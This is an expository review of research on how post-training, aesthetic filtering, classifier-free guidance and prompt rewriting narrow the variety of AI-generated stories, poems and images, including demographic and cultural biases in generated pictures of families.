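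The wording of Think's stories became much more varied, while their meanings became more similar. A user who reads several might not notice the repetition at first, because the stories repeat events rather than phrasing.

### What post-training does to a story

Measuring how much stories differ from one another shows little about what is missing from each one. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what is missing, using four versions of a larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo model: the base model, and the model after training on example answers, after training on preferences and after training on rewards.

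The researchers used three collections of human-written stories: 3,023 short stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019, 230 stories that 28 writers wrote from prompts in guided workshops, and 100 stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at 40, 60, 80 and 90% of its length, had each model write five continuations from each point, and compared these with what the author had written.

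To measure theme, the researchers turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the distance between consecutive sentences. They divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average. The result is high if a story stays on one subject for a while and then jumps to another, and low if it moves on by equal steps. For emotion, a classifier gave each sentence one main label. The "conflict" group of labels covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, so it reflects the feeling a sentence expresses, not whether characters are fighting. For style, they compared how much the writing differed from story to story. The results for *The New Yorker* were as follows.

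| | Human authors | Base model | After examples | After preferences | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Sadness or loss | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Warmth | 6.4% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
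| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Variation in style (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The final model's themes are 22% less uneven than the human authors'. The base model's are already 8% less uneven, so post-training accounts for at most about two thirds of the gap. The average distance between sentences did not shrink, so the final model's stories change subject about as much as human ones overall, but at a steadier pace.

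The first step of post-training is hard to interpret because, as Li and colleagues say, it combines the effects of the training with those of a change in prompt format. The base model received only the beginning of the story, while the later versions received a chat prompt telling them to continue it to its conclusion in the same style and at about a given length. The base model's results also look odd because its *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors, and the classifier has more chances to find an emotion in a long sentence. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more probable and may have made the base model's style more erratic.

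The step from example answers to preferences has neither problem, since both versions got the same kind of prompt and wrote sentences of more ordinary length. In that step, the share of surprise or curiosity and the variation in style both fell by almost half. Training on rewards then changed very little. We would expect this if the typicality argument is right, but other explanations also fit. For instance, the preference data might contain few adventurous stories for raters to choose from. Li and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism.

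They also consider whether post-training merely calms an overwrought draft, as a good editor would. They reject this partly because, they write, the final model is too muted and ends up farther from human authors than the base model was. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences. For conflict, the base model was 27 percentage points above the human level and the final model is 12 points below it. The final model is also closer to the human level on surprise. Their other argument is better, since *The New Yorker* employs skilled editors and its stories are the ones that the final model resembles least.

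After preference training, the model's five continuations of the same opening differed from one another less than half as much as the base model's had. One model might naturally vary less than thousands of writers, but that wouldn't explain this drop, because each set of continuations came from a single model.

The final model's stories are flatter than the human ones but no more cheerful. They contain much less anger and somewhat less warmth, but slightly more sadness and more fear. They are idealised only in that people in them get angry less often.

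How flat the model's stories seem depends on which human stories they are compared with. Conflict and surprise together made up 41% of sentences in *The New Yorker* and 23% on StoryStar, and the final model fell short of these figures by about 20 and 6 points. The three collections differed from one another by up to 17.8 points, but the model's continuations of them differed by only 3.3. The stylistic differences between the continuations also nearly disappeared, even though the prompt had asked the model to keep each story's voice.

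Post-training also lowered conflict and surprise in three other model families, but mostly without OLMo's large overshoot. On *New Yorker* stories, the combined share of conflict and surprise in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 fell from 68% to 39%, almost exactly the human level. Muted emotion therefore seems not to be an inevitable result of post-training, or at least OLMo seems to be an extreme case. Li and colleagues did not have readers judge the stories, and their classifier agreed with the reference labels on only about two thirds of test sentences. They argue that its errors would tend to hide differences between humans and models rather than create them.

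### Poems that rhyme too much

*Narrative Flattening* gave the model at least 40% of a human story to continue, and so a tone and a subject to follow. The narrowing is easier to see when the model gets only a bare request. In *Cultural Collapse*, Heuser (2025) asked nine models for poems, and when the prompt left the form open, 95% of the poems rhymed. In his collection of published verse, the share of rhymed poems stayed between 84 and 91% for about three centuries, dropped to 14% in the early twentieth century, and is 4% for postwar poets. Even when he asked the models for poems without rhyme, 53% rhymed on average, ranging from 25% for Llama to 88% for Gemini Pro.

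To test whether models copy their tendency to rhyme from their corpus, Heuser checked which poems from literary collections appeared in training data. Those that did were no more likely to rhyme than those that didn't, which rules out a bias in the training data towards the rhyming part of the literary canon. But his check doesn't cover verse outside the canon, such as song lyrics, greeting cards and amateur poems. There is a great deal of this verse and much of it rhymes, so the corpus as a whole may contain far more rhyme than his historical collection does.

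Comparing two versions of Llama 3.1 is more informative because both share the same pretraining. When asked to complete a postwar poem from its first five lines, the base model rhymed about 10% of the time and the post-trained version about 60%. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the request may have affected the two differently. Even so, the base model rhymed about as often as real postwar poems do, while the post-trained version's rhyming was more like that of poetry from an earlier century.

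Heuser calls this tendency idealisation, meaning regular and conventional form. The models he tested also idealised in a more familiar sense. When he asked them to recall whom Random House had published in a given year between 1950 and 2000, about half of the authors they listed were white, compared with 90 to 95% in reality. The models presented these lists as records, so the lists were false, not just selective. The prompt may have encouraged the error, since it offered three racial categories and asked for at least ten authors, but the models clearly weren't repeating the most common pattern in publishing history.

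### The lighthouse keeper

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to find the source of one repeated story. They gave five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each, to four assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. Three were names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven were occupations, including keeper, clockmaker and librarian, and the last was "lighthouse", which appeared in 51% of the stories. More than half of the stories from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

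If the models were simply copying the most common stories in their training data, these words should be common there too. Hamilton and Mimno looked for them in contemporary novels, and then in the web text and post-training data for OLMo 3. The table shows occurrences per million words.

| | Generated stories | Novels | Web fiction | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
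| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are more common in the post-training fiction than anywhere else the researchers looked, but still much rarer than in the generated stories. Of 78,958 stories in the post-training data, only 3,053, or just under 4%, contain any of the 11 words. The true share is probably lower, because the list includes "baker" and "mayor", which appear in all sorts of stories. Much of the post-training fiction is about characters from Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some of it is obscene, so a model that copied the most frequent pattern would write fan fiction.

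The sharpening that Zhang and colleagues describe could turn a small share into a large one. If lighthouse stories made up 4% of a model's likely output and 96 other kinds of story made up 1% each, a power of 3 would raise the lighthouse share to 40% and a power of 4 to 73%. Hamilton and Mimno's result is therefore stronger evidence against plain copying than against typicality bias. But the formula sharpens the reference model's probabilities, and Elara, which occurs about once per million words in web fiction, doesn't look like a name that model would already have favoured. The base model may still have favoured it in response to "Write a story", which overall word counts wouldn't show. All four models were finished assistants, so the experiment doesn't show at what stage of training the preference for the name appeared.

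The share of stories with one of the 11 words rises from 3.0% in the example answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reward data. This suggests that the later stages are responsible, but it is not conclusive. Preference training uses the difference between the preferred answer and the rejected one, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred stories. A small number of examples could have a large effect if the rejected stories seldom contained a lighthouse, but they would give the model little reason to favour lighthouses if the rejected stories contained one equally often.

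Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would rule out many of the stories in the data and leave harmless ones about clockmakers and lighthouse keepers. They leave the question to future work. If they are right, the idyllic tone of these stories would be a side effect of caution, even if raters had no preference for such stories.

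Hamilton and Mimno found documents that contain the words, but did not show that these documents caused the pattern. Testing that would require retraining OLMo without them and seeing whether the lighthouse disappeared. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes the study as an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents.

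A model told to avoid its usual choices might start repeating others. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. Under ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name about 7% of the time. When the researchers gave the models a list of overused names to avoid, the models began to repeat other names, many of which don't appear in civil registries.

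## How image generators arrive at the polished picture

Image generators lose variety in some of the same ways as chatbots, but they also rely on guidance, a setting that makes pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less. When someone types "a family at dinner", the result also depends on which photographs people captioned, which of those the developer kept, what raters liked, and sometimes on words added to the prompt that the user never sees.

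### Captioned and scored photographs

The best-documented training data comes from LAION, a non-profit founded in Germany. Its largest collection, LAION-5B, contains links to 5.86 billion images, along with the alternative text that web pages attach to them. Photos of most family dinners never enter the collection because they stay on someone's phone or go online without a description.

Stability AI trained the first versions of its generator Stable Diffusion on a subset of LAION's images called LAION-Aesthetics. LAION selected these images with a program that predicts, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much people will like a picture. The score rates the whole picture, not the looks of the people in it, so a gloomy photo of a handsome family might well score low. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5. About 625,000 of these, or one in 2,000, scored at least 6.5, and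 researchers often use this top group to train generators further.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined whose taste the program had learned. About 60% of its training images came, with their ratings, from an English-language photo competition site. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures that 294 AI enthusiasts had rated, and 18 volunteers rated the rest. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the program alone and said in a video that he had weighted the three sources by his "subjective taste".

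The competition ratings may have given the program a preference for cheerful subjects. Entrants competed on set themes, and pictures for themes such as fear tended to get lower scores than pictures for pleasant ones. Voters compared entries on the same theme, but the program learned from the raw average scores. A photo of a quarrel could therefore be at a disadvantage however good it was. Taylor and colleagues raised the possibility of this bias but did not test for it in pictures of family life.

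In the set that scored at least 4.5, 25 web domains supplied about 36% of the images. These were mainly online shops, stock-photo sites such as Getty Images, and web hosts. In the top group, 25 domains supplied about 52%. Roughly half of these were also in the first list, and most of the others were sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work. Stock photography is therefore a major source, but the strictest filter seems to favour the work of independent artists and photographers at least as much. Pictures whose captions mention women reached the top group more often than chance would predict, and those whose captions mention men did so less often.

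A filter of this kind has the same effect as unequal recording rates. If it keeps 60% of posed family portraits and 30% of snapshots of messy kitchens, it doubles the ratio of portraits to kitchen snapshots.

Developers have become less open, so it is uncertain how far any of this applies to current generators. In its 2024 description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Stability AI says only that the training data was varied and included synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data", without specifying what the filter removed.

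### Learning to remove noise

Most of the generators that researchers can study are diffusion models, which learn by repairing spoiled pictures. During training, a program mixes each picture with random noise:

noisy picture = α × picture + σ × noise, where α² + σ² = 1

As the noise level σ rises from 0 towards 1, the picture fades from nearly intact until hardly any of it remains. The model receives the noisy picture and the caption, and predicts the noise. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each of a few dozen steps.

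As in the system that predicted hugs and handshakes, the best prediction is an average, here of all the pictures that could lie behind the noise. This average only sets the direction of the next small step. At first the prediction is something like the average of all family dinners, a brownish blur with heads around it. After a few steps, chance features of the noise have ruled out most of the possible pictures, and by the end only one remains.

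With perfect predictions and no guidance, this procedure would produce each kind of dinner as often as it appears among the training pictures with that caption. Like next-word training, the procedure itself doesn't favour the polished picture.

### Guidance

In practice, unguided pictures tend to be poor. Developers therefore remove the caption from some of the training examples at random, so that the same model also learns to predict noise without knowing what the picture shows. While drawing, the generator makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

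guided prediction = prediction without prompt + *w* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At *w* = 1, the prediction without the prompt cancels out and there is no guidance. Higher values push the picture further towards whatever the prompt adds. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives an example in which guidance at *w* = 1.5 reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 9.62 to 2.27, for one model trained on labelled photographs.

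*Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) expresses the effect as a reweighting of pictures. The share of each picture becomes proportional to

p(picture | prompt) × [p(picture | prompt) / p(picture)]^(*w* − 1)

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals p(prompt | picture) divided by a constant, so the whole expression is proportional to

p(picture) × p(prompt | picture)^*w*

The first factor is how common the picture is in general. The second is how likely a picture of this kind is to have a caption like the prompt.

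Suppose the caption "a family at dinner" has a probability of 0.9 for a posed portrait around a laid table and 0.5 for a picture of people eating in a messy kitchen. Real caption probabilities would be far smaller, but only their ratio, 1.8, matters. The table shows the portrait's share of the two kinds of picture.

| Guidance (*w*) | Both equally common beforehand | Messy kitchens ten times as common |
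|---|---|---|
| 0 (prompt ignored) | 50% | 9% |
| 1 (no guidance) | 64% | 15% |
| 3 | 85% | 37% |
| 7.5 | 99% | 89% |

At *w* = 7.5, a common default for Stable Diffusion, the ratio of 1.8 grows to about 82. In the last column, guidance makes the rarer picture the usual result. Typicality bias in raters would not do this, because it strengthens whatever is already common. Guidance favours the pictures that are easiest to recognise as what the prompt names. A staged dinner is probably easier to recognise than a real one where somebody is standing at the fridge.

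This calculation is only an approximation. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved that two standard methods of generating images with guidance do not produce the reweighted shares. The formula would hold if the generator could apply it to finished pictures, but guidance combines predictions about noisy pictures, and the resulting errors carry through to the final image.

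In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed guidance in a simplified case. They assumed that the model represents several distinct kinds of picture for a prompt but represents pictures in general only roughly, as a single kind. Under these assumptions, guidance exaggerates the features that set each kind apart and pulls the results towards one central picture, the one the generator would produce if it started with no noise.

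They tested the second effect on FLUX-Klein-9B, a recent open model, using prompts that, without guidance, produced two versions about equally often. Some prompts gave a subject facing left or right, and others gave a flower in one of two colours. As guidance rose, the version shown in the central picture made up a growing share of the results. The reweighting formula probably wouldn't predict this, since an animal facing left fits its prompt as well as one facing right. Some pictures of the other version remained even at high guidance, as the theory also predicts. So the formula may understate the loss of variety in some cases, and its 99% figure may overstate it in others.

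Guidance settings above 1 also often oversaturate the colours, as Jiang and Ma (2026) note in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*. This may partly explain why generated pictures of dinners glow. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that a set of generated pictures most closely resembles real ones at low guidance, by the usual measures, while a score that reflects the quality of single pictures keeps rising as guidance increases. A user who wants one good picture has little reason to mind the loss of variety, and developers have a reason to set guidance high.

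### Raters' choices and rewritten prompts

Developers can tune a trained generator by having people choose between pictures, or by using a program that imitates such choices to score them. As with language models, a slight preference among raters can change the results greatly. If raters like warm light and smiling faces, tuning will add both, even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

This can be hard to notice from standard tests. Taylor and colleagues found that researchers often use LAION's program both to select training data and to evaluate generated pictures. A generator that has learned to produce the kind of picture the program rates highly will then score well for doing so.

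Some services also rewrite the prompt. OpenAI's DALL·E 3, released in 2023, used a language model to expand short requests before the image model received them. A language model might turn "a family at dinner" into "a family of four laughing around a wooden table in warm evening light". The image model would then draw four happy people because the prompt specified them. If the language model tends to repeat the same few stories, its rewrites can make the pictures less varied, and a user who doesn't see the longer prompt can't tell which model added a particular detail.

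Users and developers can also give a generator a list of things to avoid, called a negative prompt. In Stable Diffusion, the negative prompt replaces the missing caption in the guidance formula, so the picture moves away from what is listed. Under the approximate reading, this also divides each picture's weight by p(negative prompt | picture)^(*w* − 1). If one face is twice as likely as another to have a caption with "ugly" in it, then at *w* = 7.5 the negative prompt "ugly" makes it about 90 times less likely to appear, relative to the other face. The lists that people share mix technical faults such as extra limbs with words such as "ugly" and "disfigured".

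### Young faces of middling status

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied how two open image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Freepik's F-Lite, depict people. They wrote 1,496 prompts, such as "a man with a hooked nose", describing men, women and non-binary people with flattering, neutral or unflattering features. Each generator made two images per prompt, one from the prompt itself and one from a longer description written by a language model, for a total of 5,984 images.

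To rate 1,200 of these images, the researchers recruited 60 women and non-binary people in the UK who were aged 20 to 35 and often used Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok. Three raters judged each image. The raters placed 86.5% of the people pictured in the three lightest of six skin types and judged 74% to be aged 18 to 34. They agreed fairly well on both skin type and age.

The age result is the clearer sign of distortion, since people aged 18 to 34 make up far less than 74% of British adults. The skin-tone result depends more on which population it is compared with. The share of light skin is far too high for the world's population but not obviously too high for Britain's, and the study doesn't compare it with either. Some prompts also named features that favour light skin, such as blue eyes. Since all the prompts were about looks, the percentages may not apply to pictures of people at a dinner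 table.

Apparent status did not follow the same pattern, as most of the people did not look rich. Raters judged 40% of them to be middle class and 29% to be between low and middle. This suggests that generators don't idealise everything at once, although raters agreed only weakly on this question (0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

The researchers had also expected the generators to leave out unflattering features, but the ratings did not generally support this. Pictures of women from unflattering prompts matched their prompts best. Some pictures did leave out such features, such as those of men without wrinkles in response to "a man with deep wrinkles". Neither generator used a negative prompt, so the youthful faces came from other stages.

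The direct prompts and the longer descriptions did not differ significantly on any of the eight questions. This is some evidence that rewriting matters less than feared, but it is a weak test of commercial rewriting because the descriptions came from small open models, the researchers selected the most varied ones, and the original prompts already specified a feature. A rewriting model can add more of its own tendencies when the user types only four words.

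### Pictures and captions in a loop

A single picture shows little about a generator's defaults, because the prompt determines so much of it. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) reduced the starting prompt's influence by repeatedly replacing it with a description of the latest picture. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture, LLaVA, a model that describes images, wrote a caption of at most 50 words, and the caption became the next prompt. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and there were 700 runs in total, one for each of 100 deliberately varied starting prompts at each of seven temperature settings for the captions.

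One run began with a prime minister reading strategy documents, moved to people in a library, then to a grander library, and ended in a luxurious red room. Across all the runs, the final captions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, cathedral interiors, palaces, city streets at night, and domestic scenes with food. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music". Changing the temperature made little difference to where the runs ended.

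The number 12 is approximate. The grouping method returns as many groups as the analyst asks for, and the researchers chose the point where adding more groups helped little. The same method gave between 14 and 20 groups for the separate temperatures, which is odd if all of them together contain only 12. "Nearly identical" also seems too strong a description of endpoints that include both sports and villages. But the prompts had been chosen for their variety, and 100 rounds removed most of it.

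The loop exaggerates small tendencies. Suppose that in each round 5% of kitchens turn into palaces and 1% of palaces turn into kitchens. Of the runs that start in a kitchen, 5% are in a palace after one round, 59% after 20 rounds, and 83% in the long run. The long-run share depends on the ratio between the two rates, 5 to 1, and would be the same if both were ten times smaller. So the loop can show the direction of the models' bias, but a single request for a family in a kitchen would still nearly always produce a kitchen.

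The experiment also reflects the combined biases of the image generator and the captioner. LLaVA, the captioner, was told to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms", which may have favoured storms and cathedrals over washing-up. In a test of four generators with four captioning models, the choice of captioner explained about 14% of the variation in how much the captions changed from round to round, and the choice of generator explained 0.2%. Because the test measured changes in the captions, a captioner that varies its wording would score high even if the pictures stayed the same. Still, the result gives no reason to attribute the final pictures mainly to the image generator.

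Other loops have settled in similar ways. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) started its loops from photographs. After about ten rounds, fewer than 40% of the runs that began with a toilet still contained one. Fire hydrants also tended to disappear, but people, trains, elephants and apples did not. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), consecutive pictures were much alike from the second round on, including in runs that began with photographs of facial expressions.

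Defaults can also appear without a loop if the prompt gives the generator little information. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes how Midjourney, a commercial generator, returned nearly the same picture for unrelated prompts that were ambiguous or unfamiliar to it. One such picture showed a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Asking for another style changed how the picture was rendered, but the woman and the bird remained. The prompt "a family at dinner" is neither ambiguous nor unfamiliar, so such defaults would mainly affect details it leaves open, such as the room and the light.

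### Generators in 2026

Newer generators follow prompts much better, but at least one of the best still repeats itself. *ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to draw 150 abstract Chinese concepts, such as loyalty and marriage, three times each with no further detail. A language model that can read images then judged whether the pictures expressed the concept. The last column counts the concepts for which a model's three pictures were similar in both appearance and central idea.

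| Model | Pictures that express the concept | Concepts with little variety (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 90.4% | 112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Google) | 79.6% | 49 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 53.6% | 65 |
| GLM-Image | 48.7% | 19 |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 26 |
| NextStep-1.1 | 10.2% | 37 |

For marriage, GPT-Image-2 kept producing wedding rings and hearts. Viewers recognise these symbols at once, but they show a wedding more than a marriage. Either high guidance or tuning on raters' choices would produce this pattern of accurate but repetitive pictures. Wang and colleagues used the models through online services, so their results don't show which of these is responsible, or whether a service rewrote the prompts.

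More accurate models don't always produce more repetitive pictures. Gemini's model was the second most accurate, but its pictures were repetitive for less than half as many concepts as OpenAI's were. Part of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and variety comes from the weak models, whose pictures can vary because they miss the concept in different ways. Three pictures per concept is a small sample, and the automatic scores agreed only loosely with human ratings (a correlation of .36 on 90 images).

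Concepts from communication between people were the hardest. "Disagreement" averaged 0.11 out of 1 across the six models and "excuse" 0.17, while "dream" reached 0.98. Generators may leave quarrels out of family dinners partly because they can't draw them clearly, regardless of what their raters preferred. That explanation is less convincing for the strongest model, GPT-Image-2, which averaged 0.83 on the communication concepts.

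## Families in generated pictures and children's stories

A generated family can differ from real ones in who belongs to it, what its members do, and how happy or prosperous they look. Household statistics cover only who belongs to it. In the United States, married couples made up 47% of households in 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Estimates on America’s Families and Living Arrangements* (2025). About 37% of those couples had children of their own under 18, so married couples with children made up about 17% of all households, compared with about 36% in 1975. One-person households made up 29%, up from 20% in 1975, according to the local news site Gettysburg Connection's report on the same release.

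Single parents are harder to count from these figures. An earlier bulletin, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Estimates on Families and Living Arrangements*, gives about 80 million family households, in which the householder lives with at least one relative. Women without a spouse headed 15 million of them, and men without a spouse headed 6 million. Many of these householders are single parents, but others are adults who live with a sibling or an elderly parent. Same-sex couples make up a low single-digit percentage of couples who live together.

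Pictures of families needn't match these household figures. People who live alone make up 29% of American households, so a generator that matched the figures would answer 29% of requests for a family with a picture of one person. But those people are only about 12% of the population, and families extend beyond households, so a man who lives by himself may still appear in his sister's photos. Generated pictures of families can therefore leave out one-person households, but leaving out single parents or same-sex couples would be a fault. Rather than use household figures, researchers have mostly compared the results of two prompts, a generator with an image search, or a picture with what people from the country expected to see.

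### Loving and divorced families

*Hidden Bias in the Machine* compares positive family prompts, such as "a loving family", with negative ones, such as "a divorced family". It uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and Flux-1 (2024). The table shows some of the labels people gave for apparent race.

| Generator and prompts | White | Latino | East Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, positive | 90% | 0% | 7% | 3% |
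| Stable Diffusion 1.5, negative | 29% | 40% | 19% | 2% |
| Flux-1, positive | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flux-1, negative | 95% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The older generator's shift towards Latino and East Asian faces doesn't follow American family statistics. According to *Children's Family Structure, 2025*, from the NCFMR research centre at Bowling Green State University, living with two married biological parents is the most common arrangement among Hispanic, Asian and white children alike. Single-mother families are most common among Black children, yet Black people hardly appear in either set of Stable Diffusion's pictures. Latino faces also became much more common in its pictures of low-paid jobs and negative emotions, which suggests a general association with unpleasant things rather than one specific to divorce.

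Flux-1 shows no such shift, because nearly everyone in its pictures is white whatever the prompt. The newer generator no longer seems to reproduce the prejudice about divorced families, but its pictures are no more varied. The percentages for its family pictures are all multiples of five, which suggests the labellers looked at few images, perhaps 20 for each kind of prompt. If so, the difference between 90% and 95% is a single picture.

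Google's image search showed much less racial difference between positive and negative family prompts. The study gives no figures for this, but it does for places. Both generators drew Western settings for 99% of positive prompts such as "a beautiful town", while about 62% of Google's pictures were Western, 30% Asian and 8% Middle Eastern. The generators therefore seem to add to any skew in the pictures people put online. But Google may rank pictures in a way that favours variety, in which case the web would be more skewed than Google's results.

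Settings varied even less in pictures of family events. All of Stable Diffusion's wedding pictures had Western settings, as did 94% of its holiday and funeral pictures, and the labellers couldn't identify the setting in the rest. The retired people it generated were all men, as were 90% of those generated by Flux-1.

These figures need some caution because race and setting are matters of judgement, and the study doesn't report how often the labellers agreed. The text and tables also differ in places. For example, women are 77% of Stable Diffusion's hospital patients in the text and 66% in the table. Errors of this size wouldn't undo the contrast between loving and divorced families, but they could matter for smaller differences.

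### Couples, and what prompt rewriting changed

People have complained about how image generators depict families since the generators first became public. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford policy brief, reported that OpenAI's DALL-E produced stereotypically heterosexual images of marriage and family when given the prompt "happy family". Stable Diffusion produced images of couples who looked straight when given the prompt "happy couple".

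Prompt rewriting later changed part of this. *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, a 2024 Science News Explores article, reports that when Roland Meyer, a media scholar at Ruhr University Bochum, asked DALL-E for a family, the system seemed to add words such as "Black father" or "Asian mother". OpenAI had not explained exactly how the rewriting worked. Such rewriting changes only the features that the added words mention. In the same article, Kalluri says that none of the families in her research seemed to have two mothers or two fathers.

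Rewriting requests can also introduce errors. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini for a picture of the Apollo 11 crew and got a white man, a Black man and a woman, although the real crew were three white men. Google apologised and temporarily stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The same kind of rewriting would not cause this kind of error in a request for "a family", because that request has no single right answer.

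In *Exclusive Flux*, Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues looked at couples in more detail. They used Fluxmania V, a modified version of Flux from the sharing site CivitAI, to make 160 images for each of 30 prompts. They then sorted the images by how the people in them presented themselves.

| Prompt | A man and a woman | Two women | Two men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A romantic couple | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| A romantic couple with their family | 89% | 2% | 2% |
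| A romantic couple at a Pride parade | 75% | 11% | 7% |
| A romantic same-sex couple | 82.5% | 5% | 9% |
| A romantic lesbian couple | 24% | 74% | 0% |
| A romantic gay couple | 17.5% | 0% | 79% |

The 3% in the first row is not obviously below the real share of same-sex couples. Vonderhaar and colleagues take it as clear evidence of bias, but they also say that they can't define the right percentage. The shortage of male couples is somewhat stronger evidence. Across the 16 prompts that didn't ask for LGBTQ+ couples, 58 images showed two women and 23 showed two men. When the couple had their family with them, there were three images of each.

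The fourth row shows a plainer failure, because most of the images did not match the prompt. Many were pornographic pictures of a man and a woman, so the model may have been responding to the word "sex". The phrase "same-gender" produced less pornography but even more heterosexual couples (92.5%), so users have to know which wording works.

Across both sets of prompts, the images also showed 54% of men in gay couples partly or fully naked, compared with 15% of men in heterosexual couples. Vonderhaar and colleagues tested a modified version of Flux and not the original, so some of this difference may come from the modifications.

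### Who does the housework

An image generator could draw many kinds of families and still show every mother doing housework. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, studied what men and women do in generated pictures. They used 3,217 prompts that didn't specify the person's gender, 1,405 of which described activities that American crowdworkers said they had recently done. Five open generators, all versions of Flux or Stable Diffusion 3, each drew 200 pictures per prompt.

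Software then cut each person out of the picture, and a model that can read images labelled the person's apparent gender. The cropping kept the model from guessing based on the background, such as a kitchen. On images that people had also labelled, the model's labels almost always matched theirs. The researchers kept about 2.3 million of the 3.2 million pictures, dropping those without a clearly gendered person and those that showed both a man and a woman.

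| Activity | Pictures that showed women |
|---|---|
| Baby care | 88% |
| Baking | 76% |
| Grocery shopping | 76% |
| Laundry | 68% |
| Washing dishes | 66% |
| Cleaning and vacuuming | 56% |
| Watering the lawn | 46% |
| Regular paid work | 34% |
| Mowing the lawn | 15% |
| Watching television | 13% |
| Outdoor work on the house | 5% |

The generators drew more men than women overall, so even vacuuming, at 56% women, is above their average. An uneven share can still be accurate. Women still do more of the laundry than men in most countries, so the 68% for laundry may be close to the truth. The 13% for watching television is much harder to defend, because women watch a great deal of television too.

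Girrbach and colleagues compare their results mainly with older research on which chores couples regard as women's or men's work. They conclude that generators amplify stereotypes but acknowledge that they can show this numerically only for occupations, where employment statistics exist. Surveys in which people record how they spend their day would provide a similar basis for comparison for chores.

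The pattern may be weaker than it used to be. In the earlier Stanford tests, "a person cleaning" produced only faces with stereotypically feminine features, but those tests used different prompts and models. Among the newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and the faster version of Flux drew more men doing housework than the others.

Dropping every picture with both a man and a woman made the counts cleaner, but it removed most of what a study of family life would need. The results don't show who cooks when a generator draws a couple in a kitchen, or which parent holds the baby.

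### Families as people from ten countries expect them

Some errors are visible only to people who know the custom in the picture. For *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) collected 983 prompts about everyday customs in ten countries and had four generators draw them. Three people from the relevant country scored each picture 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it fitted the prompt. Anyone who gave less than 1 had to say whether the problem was with something the prompt mentioned or something people from the country would expect without being told.

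A prompt for a Chinese couple receiving their parents' blessing produced pictures without the parents. Pictures of families sharing dumplings at Chinese New Year showed steamed buns instead. In a generated Hindu wedding, the bride and groom exchanged vows without the sacred fire or the priest. A viewer from another culture might notice only the missing parents.

Raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. In 68% of those cases they found fault with something stated in the prompt, and in 49% with something unstated (some cases had both faults). About two thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned explicit parts of the prompt, compared with about a third from Japan and Iran, where raters more often complained that the right clothes, rituals or surroundings were missing. OpenAI's GPT-Image had the highest average score, 0.85, and Flux had the lowest, 0.63.

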